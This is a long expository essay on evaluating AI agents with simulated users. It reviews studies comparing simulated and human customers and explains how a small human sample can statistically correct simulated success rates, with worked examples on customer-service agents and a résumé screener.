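In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The person typed only a name and postcode when asked, didn't know which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o replied in full sentences, thanked the agent and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The person repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do. These examples illustrate the fourth area better than its score does, because the score counts angry words and changes of plan anywhere in a conversation, not only right after the agent makes a mistake.

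The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human users. It completed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%, so Zhou and colleagues call simulation an "easy mode".

### Similar outcomes from dissimilar users

The outcome error in the index measures how closely a simulator reproduces the agent's success rate with human customers. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, took the gap between the success rates with simulated and human customers at each level, and averaged the gaps, weighting each level by its number of tasks. The average gap between groups of people was 0.081, or 8.1 percentage points. GPT-4o had the smallest gap of the simulators in the paper's main comparison, at 0.096. In the full results for all 31 simulators, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gap was 0.081, the same as between groups of people.

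This is much closer to human performance than the index suggests, but the result should be treated with caution. If the tasks were spread evenly over the five levels, two groups of people who behaved identically would still differ by roughly 0.09 by chance, so the measure can't distinguish a good simulator from a slightly better one. The lowest of 31 errors is also partly due to luck.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's index was 60.3, the fourth lowest. GPT-5.1 had a much higher index, 73.5, but also a much larger outcome error, 0.172. The index is therefore a poor basis for choosing a simulator to measure how often an agent succeeds. It gives outcomes only a sixth of the weight, so the large difference in outcome error between these two simulators changes it by just 1.5 points. The tester needs output match, which a polite, wordy simulated customer can produce if the agent handles polite and blunt customers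 equally well. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) says it is still unclear whether existing measures reliably identify simulators unfit for testing agents, particularly agents that write code or documents with the user.

The definition of success is a separate problem. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's program marked as failures, and thought it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as successes. Even a perfect simulator would not remove this disagreement, which comes from the table of losses.

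### Speakers of different kinds of English

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) had already used the same measure of outcome error with a wider range of people. Its participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each did four of 18 retail tasks from τ-bench. GPT-4o was the agent and, in the main comparison, also the simulated customer.

The agent's success rate varied with the model that simulated the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This gap of about 9 points is larger than the lead many developers would announce for a new agent.

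On the 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% with people in the United States. The 45.2% combines groups with very different success rates.

| Participants | Agent's success | Average gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
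| US, African American English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The average success rate with simulated users was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but more than 10 points too high for speakers of African American English. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% of the time with speakers of African American English, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The overall difference between the two dialects remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But they recruited only White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American English, so the study can't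 show how much of the difference comes from dialect itself.

The evidence about countries is weaker, and differences in success between them were not statistically significant. Each group of about 40 people supplied about 160 conversations, or about 27 at each of the six levels of difficulty. With so few conversations, chance alone would produce an average gap of 7 or 8 points. Young speakers of African American and Indian English had the worst fit, but the ranking of the younger groups could easily change in a second study.

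Conversations with people and with simulated customers also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind, matched for difficulty. In conversations with people, they blamed the user for 62% of failures and the agent for 24%. With simulated customers, they blamed the user for 40% and the agent for 49%. A firm that looked only at simulated failures would probably focus on the agent's mistakes, such as leaving out information it should have given. It might never notice that many customers misunderstand what the agent is asking them.

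### Hard tasks and moderate ones

Zhou and colleagues found that simulators make agents look better than they are. Seshadri and colleagues found the same for moderately difficult tasks, but found that simulation made the agent look worse on the hardest ones. The agent succeeded with 39.0% of the US participants on tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, and with 30.8% on tasks where it never succeeded with simulated customers.

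The two studies disagree less than this suggests. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the simulated success rate averaged over all levels was also too high, by about 5 points. Zhou and colleagues report only one success rate for all 165 tasks and an outcome error that ignores the direction of each gap, so their simulators could have underestimated the agent's success rate on hard tasks while overestimating it on the rest.

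Some of the pattern at the extremes may come from how Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks. They ran each task five times with a simulated customer and used the number of successes both to set its difficulty and as its simulated score. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing all five runs (0.8⁵), which would put it in the hardest group with a score of zero. New runs with the same simulator would probably give a higher score. The same effect makes the easiest tasks look too easy. It can't readily explain the 21-point gap at the 60% level, but that level contained only three tasks. When the researchers prompted the simulator to be less polite and repeated the runs, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level, partly because of the new prompt and partly, no doubt, by chance. A tester can avoid this problem by sorting the tasks with one set of runs and scoring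 them with another.

The remaining differences are harder to separate. The agent was GPT-5.2 in one study and GPT-4o in the other. About two-thirds of Zhou and colleagues' participants were White, while nearly half of the US participants in the other study spoke African American English. Zhou and colleagues also had a language model check whether each person had played the part properly, and kept only the conversations that passed. This check removed careless participants but may also have removed some misunderstandings that a real agent has to deal with.

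### Asking or training a model to behave like a user

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5 mini behave more like a human user on 50 tasks by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. With these instructions, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the outcome error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human share of 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%.

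Seshadri and colleagues had mixed results too. Asking for less politeness reduced the average gap by 4.9 points for speakers of African American English but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city reduced the gap by 7.9 points for Indian participants, increased it by 8.6 points for Kenyans and hardly changed it for Nigerians.

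Other researchers have trained models on what users write. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), Naous and colleagues trained such models on real conversations with chatbots and found that more realistic users substantially lowered the measured performance of assistants. This fits the idea of an easy mode, but a lower score doesn't prove realism, since a simulator that forgets its own order number also makes the agent fail. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent did worse with all four specially trained simulators than with people. The researchers attribute this to the simulators' poor understanding of complex instructions. One of the four, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

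UserLM-8B does better when it only has to sound like a chatbot user. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 real chatbot conversations, summarised what each user wanted, and had seven simulators pursue the same goals. Real users averaged 150 words per conversation, UserLM-8B averaged 90, and the six prompted simulators averaged between 309 and 2,102. The simulators generally disclosed more about themselves than real users did and gave much more positive feedback. UserLM-8B's vocabulary, however, was far less varied than that of real users.

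*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model described each user's behavior, such as how they made requests, gave background and responded. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across them. On their main measure, where 0 means identical distributions, the best simulator scored 0.25 for coding and 0.41 for writing. Matched groups of real users differed from each other by only 0.03 and 0.02.

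The study found this problem even in recent models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the smallest gaps for coding. A simple classifier could tell real from simulated users by the descriptions alone at least 90.9% of the time, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.82. Many simulators resembled each other much more closely than they resembled people. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, rarely reproduced the terse, businesslike manner of many real users on coding tasks, and added greetings and enthusiastic thanks. Choosing at random between two simulators with different habits for each conversation helped a little. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 together scored 0.23 for coding, compared with 0.25 for either alone.

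Some of the measured gap may come from the chatbots rather than the simulators. The simulators talked to Qwen3.5, a 2026 model, while the real users had talked to older chatbots. People write differently when they get different replies, so the real users might also have written differently to Qwen3.5.

Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, used this dependence to test simulators. They paid 897 people to shop for clothes with a chatbot, and sent about a fifth of the tasks to a deliberately bad one that misread requests and drifted off topic. They then built three simulators: one with only a prompt, one that was also given three similar human conversations at each turn, and one trained on human conversations. In the key experiment, the last two were given only conversations with the good chatbot, then tested with the bad one.

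Two of the three simulators became more frustrated, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people did, and they adapted more realistically than the third, which had only a prompt. A firm comparing an old agent with a new one needs simulators that adapt realistically, because it has no human conversations with the new one. A trained detector still identified nearly all the conversations from all three simulators, and even a program that looked only at single words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time. The experiment also covers only one kind of bad chatbot.

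Meshi and colleagues also asked the shoppers how satisfied they had been at each turn. Ratings from a language model that read the transcripts correlated only weakly with the shoppers' own ratings (a rank correlation of 0.17), as did ratings from human readers (0.16). The model's ratings correlated much more strongly with the readers' ratings (0.58). A satisfaction score from a model or an outside reader is therefore a poor guide to how the customer felt.

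### What role-play leaves untested

The participants in the medical, customer-service and clothes-shopping studies all played roles that the researchers had assigned, so they did not have the needs they expressed. The chatbot logs that Liu, Mehri and their colleagues used come from people with real needs, but their hidden states are unknown, so a model had to guess from the text what each user wanted.

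An assigned task also assumes that the user wants to complete it. A τ-bench customer, human or simulated, is told to return the air purifier and can't decide halfway through that it isn't worth the trouble. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied people who were free to give up, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent for a Chinese matchmaking service and parents looking for a partner for their child. The parent paid in 793 of these conversations.

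Chen took 374 conversations, about half of them with buyers, and stopped each at up to three points. At each point, a language model read the real conversation so far and wrote the parent's next message. Another call to a model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4). Both messages continue the same real conversation, so differences from earlier turns can't affect the comparison. This also means the method doesn't measure how differences would build up over a full simulation.

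The simulated messages were too keen by only 0.09 of a step for parents who eventually bought, but by 0.40 of a step for those who didn't. Among non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, while 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones showed the parent considering the offer. Where a real parent wrote that they were busy, the simulated one might ask about the price.

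Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. The average error almost disappeared, but the simulator was now 0.10 of a step too keen for non-buyers and 0.19 too reluctant for buyers. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other, and that a faithful simulator would show no difference in error between them.

That conclusion holds the simulator to a standard that even a perfect one would fail. The simulator has no information about who will eventually buy, while the real parent's next message often gives some indication of it. Suppose that, at the same point in a conversation, future buyers are on average 0.3 of a step keener than future non-buyers, and that 28% of parents will buy, as in the full data. A perfect simulator's messages would reflect the mix of both groups. On average, they would be 0.28 × 0.3 = 0.08 of a step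 too keen for the non-buyers and 0.22 too reluctant for the buyers, which is very close to what Chen found after the new instruction. The contrast between the two groups therefore doesn't show that the instruction failed.

The simulated parents' excess enthusiasm without that instruction does look real. Buyers made up about half the sample, compared with 28% of all customers, which should have made the real parents look keener than usual. The simulated parents were still keener. The difference was largest after the agent made a sales pitch, when 75% of the simulated parents' messages showed them considering the offer, compared with 45% of the real parents' messages. A firm that tuned its sales agent on such simulated customers would teach it to pitch too often, and would learn little about how it treats people who want to leave.

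## Correcting simulated results with a small human sample

Suppose a firm tests its customer-service agent on a simulated customer and can also afford to have 100 real people try the agent. It can use the human results to check the simulator and, if they match well, rely on simulation from then on. Or it can use human results to correct each estimate it gets from simulation. Hullman and colleagues, writing about simulated participants in behavioural science, call the first approach *validate-then-simulate* and the second *statistical calibration*.

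### Checking once or correcting every time

The main attraction of validate-then-simulate is that researchers can use a simulator that has passed its check to study people whom nobody can recruit, such as patients in the middle of an emergency. Some of the checks have gone well. Hullman and colleagues cite two large comparisons in which effect sizes in models and in people correlated at roughly 0.5 and 0.85. They also cite Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,000 people at length and built a simulated version of each. The simulated people matched the real people's survey answers 85% as well as the real people matched their own answers two weeks later.

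Manning and Horton's design, which Hullman and colleagues describe, makes the check quite rigorous. They first define every scenario they want to cover, for instance by combining all the settings of an economic game. They draw scenarios at random and collect human answers, then use some of the answers to choose a prompt and the rest to measure its accuracy. The measured accuracy applies to the whole set of scenarios, even if the model memorised some of them in training.

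Accuracy on individual cases still doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. Suppose a simulator overstates an agent's success with young customers by 5 points and understates it with old ones by 5. If the two groups are equally large, the overall success rate is right, but the difference between the groups is wrong by 10 points. To rule out errors like this, a tester would need to know how the simulator's mistakes relate to every variable in the analysis. Hullman and colleagues point out that a tester who knew this would have little need for the simulation.

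The replication by Cui and colleagues shows that a model can reproduce most real effects and still be misleading. Suppose that a single model had both of the highest rates, finding 81% of the effects that exist in people and 83% of those that don't, and that 10 of 100 possible effects are real. The model would report about 8 of the real effects and 75 of the others, so only about 10% of its findings would be real, the same share as before the simulation. A check that counted only the reproduced effects would miss this problem. The two rates are maximums and may come from different models, so this example is close to a worst case.

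The argument for correction is that it doesn't require a good simulator. A poor one wastes money and may add noise, but it doesn't bias the result, because the human data are used to measure its error. This argument is the stronger one when a firm will act on the result, whether an error rate or a sum of money. A tester who only wants to find possible failures can manage without the correction, since a person can check each failure afterwards.

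### Adding the average difference

The best-known correction is *prediction-powered inference*. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, trace its logic to the difference estimator, a much older method from survey statistics. For the customer-service agent, prediction-powered inference works as follows.

1. Draw 10,000 tasks at random from the population of interest, run the agent on each with a simulated customer, and record a 1 for success and a 0 for failure. Say the average is 0.70.
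2. Draw another 100 tasks from the same population. Have a person do each one with the agent, and run the simulated customer on the same 100 tasks. Say the agent succeeds with people 60 times and with simulated customers 72 times.
3. Take the average human-minus-simulated difference on the shared tasks, 0.60 − 0.72 = −0.12, and add it to the average from the large set.

Corrected estimate = 0.70 + (0.60 − 0.72) = 0.58

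Let Y be the human result on a task and f the simulated one. The average of f over the large set estimates E(f), and the average of Y − f over the shared tasks estimates E(Y) − E(f). Their sum therefore estimates E(Y), the success rate with people, however wrong f is.

The same sum can be written as 0.60 + (0.70 − 0.72). The simulated customers did slightly better on the shared tasks than on the large set, which suggests that the 100 shared tasks happened to be a little easier than average. The correction therefore lowers the human score by 2 points.

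With n shared tasks and N others, the variance of the estimate is

Var(f) / N + Var(Y − f) / n

A pass-or-fail score with average p has variance p(1 − p). On the shared tasks this is 0.24 for people and 0.2016 for simulated customers. The variance of the difference also depends on ρ, the correlation between the two scores across tasks:

Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2ρ √(Var(Y) × Var(f))

If ρ is 0.3, this comes to 0.310, and the standard error of the corrected estimate is √(0.2016/10,000 + 0.310/100) = 0.056. The 100 human results alone have a standard error of √(0.24/100) = 0.049, so the correction makes the estimate less precise. If ρ is 0.75, the standard error falls to 0.034, much lower than with human data alone. ρ can't exceed 0.76 here, because even if the simulated customers succeeded on every task on which people succeeded, they would also succeed on 12 others.

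A correlation of 0.3 means that the human and simulated results match on about 68 of the 100 tasks, and 0.75 means that they match on about 87. Unrelated results would match on about 54. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), when the simulated set is large, the correction loses precision if the variance of the simulated results is more than twice their covariance with the human results. In this example, that means correlations below about 0.46.

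### Choosing how much to trust the simulator

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, remove this risk by giving the simulated results a weight, λ:

Estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average on the large set − simulated average on the shared tasks)

A weight of 1 gives the plain correction and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. The expected value is the same for any fixed weight, so the tester can choose the one that gives the smallest variance:

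λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)]

This is about 0.32 at a correlation of 0.3 and 0.81 at 0.75. The corrected success rate is then 0.594 or 0.584. With the best weight, the n human cases are as informative as

n / [1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)]

human cases would be without simulation. Statisticians call this number the *effective sample size*. The table compares the two corrections with human data alone, which have a standard error of 0.049.

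| Correlation | Standard error, plain correction | Standard error, tuned weight | What 100 human cases are worth with the tuned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.056 | 0.047 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 133 |
| 0.75 | 0.034 | 0.033 | 226 |

At a correlation of 0.75, the 95% interval for the agent's success rate is 52% to 65%, compared with 50% to 70% from the human data alone. The simulated results alone would give 69% to 71%, which is far narrower but probably wrong.

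Whether this is worth doing depends on the prices of human and simulated conversations. Suppose a conversation with a person costs $20 and a simulated one costs 10 cents. At a correlation of 0.3, the firm would spend $1,000 on 10,000 simulated conversations and gain as much precision as from ten more people, who would cost $200. With only 1,000 simulated conversations, which cost $100, the 100 people would give as much precision as 109, and the extra nine people would cost $180. At a correlation of 0.75, the 10,000 simulated conversations would add as much precision as 126 more people, who would cost $2,520. The firm can estimate the correlation from a pilot of about 50 shared tasks before paying for the rest.

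The tester can also run the simulated customer several times on each task and use the average as f. Averaging makes the simulated score less random, which usually raises the correlation, but the tester has to average the same way for every task in both sets.

### Finding a human counterpart for a simulated case

The gain comes entirely from the correlation between human and simulated results, which exists only if each human result is paired with a simulated one. A test built from hidden states may lack such pairs. When a tester draws the state "qualified" and has a model write a résumé, the résumé matches no real person, so the tester has no human result to subtract.

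Without pairs, the tester can still compare averages within each state, but using the difference to correct the simulated rate only gives back the human rate. For example, the résumé screener rejects 20% of qualified people but only 10% of generated qualified applicants. Adding the 10-point difference to the simulated rate gives 20% again, because the simulated averages cancel, apart from noise. In the formula, unpaired results have a covariance of zero, so the best weight is zero.

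Correcting each state separately therefore gives the right answer but no extra precision. With 100 real résumés from qualified people and 100 from unqualified ones, the firm would estimate the screener's risk at about $1,250 per applicant, with a standard error of about $184. A million generated résumés wouldn't reduce that error. The measured gap is mainly useful for cases the human data don't cover, such as a new version of a chatbot that no real customer has used. But applying the old gap to the new version assumes that the gap hasn't changed, which the correction doesn't guarantee.

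Pairing is easier for conversations because the tester can give the same task to a person and a simulated customer, as in the customer-service and medical studies described earlier. The tester writes the list of tasks and can draw as many as needed. The result applies to that list, which may not resemble what customers ask for.

A tester can also pair each real person with a simulation of that person. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of language models tuned to individual users, does this with GPT-4o. Each simulated user receives a real participant's demographic details, self-described values, and written instructions for how a model should behave. In one version, the simulated user reads and ranks the participant's four conversations with different models. In the other, it holds its own conversations with all four models before ranking them. Ranking the participant's conversations is easier, but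 it requires transcripts that exist only for people who took part, so a tester who wants thousands of extra simulated users needs the second version.

The tester can produce pairs of résumés in the same way, by recording a real applicant's experience, degree and projects, having the model write a résumé from them, and running the screener on both the real résumé and the simulated one. But the large simulated set then needs the features of many more applicants from the same population. If the tester draws them from tables built from the same 200 real applicants, the large set contains almost no new information about the population, and a standard error that treats it as independent will be too small. Wei and Zhu had a better source for their surveys, a census file with the same background questions and more than three million records. Few employers have a similar file for people known to be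 qualified.

Even with pairs, a single correction may not suit every state or kind of task. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers made their agent look too good on moderately hard tasks and too bad on the hardest. If the shared tasks are a random sample, this doesn't bias the overall estimate, but it makes the differences more variable and so reduces the gain in precision. Applying the average correction to the hardest tasks alone, however, would move their score in the wrong direction. One remedy is to correct each group separately and let the weight vary between groups; *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* reports that this can improve precision further. Hullman and colleagues, drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues, describe another remedy, which is to fit a model that predicts the simulator's error from the task's features and subtract that prediction from each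 simulated result. If the model is inaccurate, the corrected results will still be biased.

Correcting each group separately leaves few human cases for each correction. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, ask when data from other groups can help. Applying the average correction to every group biases the results if the simulator's error differs between groups. If the simulator is 10 points too optimistic about one group and 2 points too optimistic about another, an average correction of 6 points leaves each group's result wrong by 4 points.

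Their solution uses the other groups only to learn how model scores translate into human ones, then applies the usual correction with the group's own human data. They tested it on language models' answers to questions about the 2024 US election, where people and GPT-5 mini rated how much an answer changed when the prompt described a different user. Borrowing from other groups produced narrower intervals. They also prove that in large samples the method improves on the tuned weight only if the translation is curved, because tuning already accounts for any rescaling. A pass-or-fail score takes only two values, and a straight line can fit any translation of two values, so the method can't improve on the tuned weight in the customer-service example.

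### When the correction fails

The human cases have to come from the population the tester wants to study. If all 100 customers are volunteers from one online panel, the corrected estimate applies to that panel. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded about 11 points more often with speakers of Standard American English than with speakers of African American English. Human data from only the first group would therefore correct the simulation towards the wrong number for everyone else, and the narrow interval would make that number look reliable. Weighting can help when the tester knows how the sample differs from the population. Hullman and colleagues describe a method by Guerdan and colleagues that combines weights with predicted results and remains valid if either the weights or the predictions are right.

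The large simulated set and the shared set also need the same mix of tasks. Suppose the 100 shared tasks are a random sample of real requests, but the 10,000 others contain too many easy refunds, which raises their simulated average from 0.70 to 0.76. The plain correction then gives 0.76 − 0.12 = 0.64 instead of 0.58. The correction can't detect this error because it measures the simulator's mistakes only on the shared tasks.

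The simulator also must not be trained on the human results used to correct it. Suppose the firm trains its simulated customer on the 100 human conversations, and the simulator then reproduces their outcomes perfectly but behaves as before on other tasks. The measured difference is zero, so the corrected estimate is 0.70, the same as if the firm had no human data. Exposure to the tasks themselves is less serious. If the tester picks the shared tasks at random from the full list, tasks from the model's training data will be about as common among the shared tasks as in the full list.

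A firm that wants to train the simulator therefore has to divide its human data between training and correction. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested different divisions of 1,000 answers from a diet survey. The corrected estimate was closest to the truth with 200 answers for training and 800 for correction. Using more for training could increase precision but made the results less reliable.

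An overall correction can also worsen the estimate for a particular group. In the same diet survey, Krsteski and colleagues used 100 human answers to correct a trained model's average. The error fell in six of the seven reported groups, but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. The usual confidence intervals rely on large-sample approximations, so a group with only ten human cases needs more data before its interval is reliable.

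### How much precision studies have gained

In theory, a tuned estimate is no worse in large samples than one based on human data alone, but the gains have been small when the simulator has to predict people's answers.

| Human data | Predictions from | Average gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 decisions in moral dilemmas (Broska and colleagues, cited by Hullman and colleagues) | Language model | At most 13% |
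| 100 answers to each of three survey questions (Krsteski and colleagues) | Four ways of using language models | About 2–7% |
| 83 outcomes from two US surveys (Wei and Zhu) | Best language model | About 3% |
| The same 83 outcomes | Conventional models trained on survey data | About 7–12% |

Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones, and the combined data gave estimates at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions alone would give. For a simple average, a correlation of about 0.35 between predicted and human decisions would be enough to produce that gain.

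Krsteski and colleagues show how much the tuned weight matters. Without correction, the average error of the four language-model methods ranged from 35% to 86%. (The paper gives the range as 24–86%, but the 24% is for a baseline that used no language model.) The plain correction removed most of the error, but left 100 human answers worth only 57 to 68 on average. With tuned weights, the average errors fell to between 3% and 5%, some of which is ordinary sampling error, and 100 answers were worth between 101 and 114, depending on the question and the method. The average weights for the three questions were 0.05, 0.15 and 0.3, so the procedure largely ignored the simulated answers.

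In Wei and Zhu's study, some outcomes were much more predictable than others. The largest gains were 34–36%, for measures such as self-rated health and physical limitations, while many political and moral attitudes gained little. Conventional models did better than language models where earlier surveys provided enough training data. But for self-rated health, GPT-5 mini predicted answers about as well as a conventional model trained on nearly 1,000 people, which makes it useful for a question that nobody has asked before.

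The method has done far better with images. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated the share of spiral galaxies from 1.36 million pictures, using a classifier to predict what a human labeller would say. The classifier was very accurate, and the confidence intervals were much narrower than with human labels alone. Opinions are harder to predict because a person's age and education don't determine them, whereas a picture shows the galaxy's shape. Hullman and colleagues add that people often answer the same question differently on different occasions, which limits how accurate any predictor can be.

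Agent tests may fall in between. The simulated customer receives the full task, and some tasks are hard for an agent whoever the customer is, so the correlation could be higher than in surveys. But Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human data to measure the simulator's error would be just as happy using that data alone. At a correlation of 0.3, most firms would probably be just as happy with only the human data.

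### How many people a model is worth

The effective sample size measures how much a simulator adds to human data that the tester already has. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, ask how much a simulator is worth on a new question with no human data. Their method needs similar questions with known human answers. For each of these questions, they build confidence intervals from increasing numbers of simulated answers. The interval shrinks around the simulated average and eventually excludes the human average. They choose the largest number of simulated answers at which the intervals still contain the human average often enough, and use that number for the new question.

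Suppose 60% of simulated people say yes but the true share is 40%, an error of 20 points. A random poll of 23 people has a margin of error of about 20 points, so if the model's errors on similar questions are rarely larger than that, its simulated answers are about as informative as a poll of 23 people. Huang and colleagues tested eight models on 385 opinion questions and 412 school mathematics questions, and confidence intervals based on this equivalent sample size missed the human average about as often as intended, or less.

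This method gives a tester a valid interval without new human data, but only if the new test resembles the old ones. The guarantee also holds on average across questions, not for each one. Few firms have enough past comparisons to use the method well. For a 95% interval, its simpler version allows misses on at most 2.5% of the known questions, so with fewer than 40 questions it allows none.

Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, measure how many real observations a conventional model needs to predict individuals as well as the language model does. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of people in a US household survey and compared its predictions with those of two standard methods trained on the survey. Each range below covers both methods.

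| Outcome | GPT-4 is worth at least |
|---|---|
| Owning a home | 590–676 people |
| Drinking alcohol | 41–59 people |
| Hourly wage | 17–20 people |
| Smoking | 1 person |

These are lower limits at 95% confidence. GPT-4's error rate was almost the same for smoking (23%) as for home ownership (24%), yet its predictions were worth hundreds of people for one and possibly only one person for the other. A simulator can therefore look accurate by its raw error rate but provide almost no useful information about the question. Because the values differ so much between questions about the same people, a good result on one task is a poor reason to trust the simulator on another.

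### When there are no human data

A tester who has neither human results nor a collection of similar tests can't use data to correct the simulated score, but can work out how wrong the score would have to be to change the decision.

The résumé screener makes wrong decisions about 10% of generated applicants in each state, which gives a simulated risk of $625 per applicant. Interviewing everybody costs $2,250. If the real error rates are e₁ for qualified applicants and e₂ for unqualified ones, the real risk is

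0.1 × e₁ × $40,000 + 0.9 × e₂ × $2,500 = $4,000e₁ + $2,250e₂

Without assumptions, each error rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and the risk anywhere from $0 to $6,250. That range is certain to contain the true risk but is too wide to be useful. If the tester assumes that neither error rate is off by more than 10 points, the risk is between $0 and $1,250, and the screener is clearly better than interviewing everybody.

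Nobody can verify the 10 points without human data, so finding the break-even point is more informative. If both error rates equal e, the risk is $6,250e, which reaches $2,250 when e is 36%. The screener would have to make mistakes 26 points more often on real résumés than on generated ones before the firm should switch to interviewing everybody. If only the error rate for qualified applicants is wrong, it could rise to just over 50% before the firm should switch.

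A claim about savings is much easier to overturn. Suppose the firm will buy the screener only if it saves at least $1,500 per applicant. The simulated saving is $1,625, but the real saving falls below $1,500 if both error rates exceed 12%. A gap of 2 points between the simulated and real error rates would therefore be enough to change the firm's decision.

Other studies give a rough idea of how large the gap could be. In the customer-service study with 31 simulators, general-purpose simulators overstated the agent's success rate by up to 14 points. In the medical study, simulated patients named a relevant condition over 26 points more often than people did. A gap that size would be just large enough to reverse even the decision to use the screener. Both studies tested conversations, so they are only a loose guide to résumés. Still, a firm with no human data could reasonably use this evidence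 to begin a trial of the screener, but it shouldn't put $1,500 per applicant in its budget.

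## Applying simulated results to a system in use

Suppose a firm knows the base rate, and within each state its résumé screener treats generated résumés exactly as it treats real ones. The simulated risk then equals the real risk of $1,250 per applicant. That figure describes people who applied before the screener went live. Once the screener starts making decisions, it can change what applicants write, which outcomes the firm sees and who applies next.

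### Applicants who learn the rule

The screener interviews anyone whose résumé describes a finished project, as 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants' résumés do. Suppose word gets out, and half of the applicants without a project add one. The shares rise to 90% and 60%, and the risk becomes

0.1 × 0.1 × $40,000 + 0.9 × 0.6 × $2,500 = $400 + $1,350 = $1,750

The saving over interviewing everybody falls from $1,000 to $500 per applicant. If everyone adds a project, the screener interviews everybody and saves nothing.

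Thieves probably adapt faster to fraud checks, because they find out at once whether a payment went through. If a payment of $900 fails, a thief can try three payments of $300 a minute later. In both examples, p(x|s) depends on the system's rule, so texts people wrote before the launch can't show what people will write afterwards. A tester can at least try a plausible response, for instance by telling a model that the employer looks for finished projects and having it revise each generated résumé accordingly.

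The best measurements of this kind of change come from Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, scored how closely each proposal for a coding job fitted the job post. Before language models became common, raising that score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Employers had good reason to pay more for closely fitted proposals, which took effort and predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Once language models were common, the score no longer predicted completion among hired workers.

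The site introduced a proposal-writing tool in April 2023. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) analyzes 5.8 million bids from January to September of that year. After the launch, workers used the tool for 16.8% of all proposals and mostly sent its drafts with little or no editing. The correlation between how well a proposal fit the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52%, even for proposals written without the tool. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. A screener tuned on proposals from early 2023 would therefore have relied on a clue that employers were already starting to distrust.

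It is less clear how much this harms hiring. Galdin and Silbert's model estimates that if proposals contained no information about ability, employers would hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion after the tool's launch, though they call this result preliminary. The two findings are compatible, because the model removes all information about ability from proposals, while the tool wrote only about a sixth of them. Overall hiring could also stay the same while different workers get the jobs.

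### Does AI-written human text make simulation more realistic?

Generated text might resemble real text more closely if applicants use language models too. In the simplest case, a share α of applicants submit text that follows the same distribution as the tester's generator, while the rest write as before. The total variation distance between real and generated text then shrinks to (1 − α) times its old value. With α at 16.8%, a distance of 0.7 would fall to 0.58.

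The share is probably higher than 16.8% now. The latest version of Cui and colleagues' paper dates from November 2026, but its data end in September 2023, and the 16.8% excludes workers who pasted a job post into GPT-4. The paper also cites a 45% rise in job applications that LinkedIn reported in 2025, which many observers attribute largely to generative AI.

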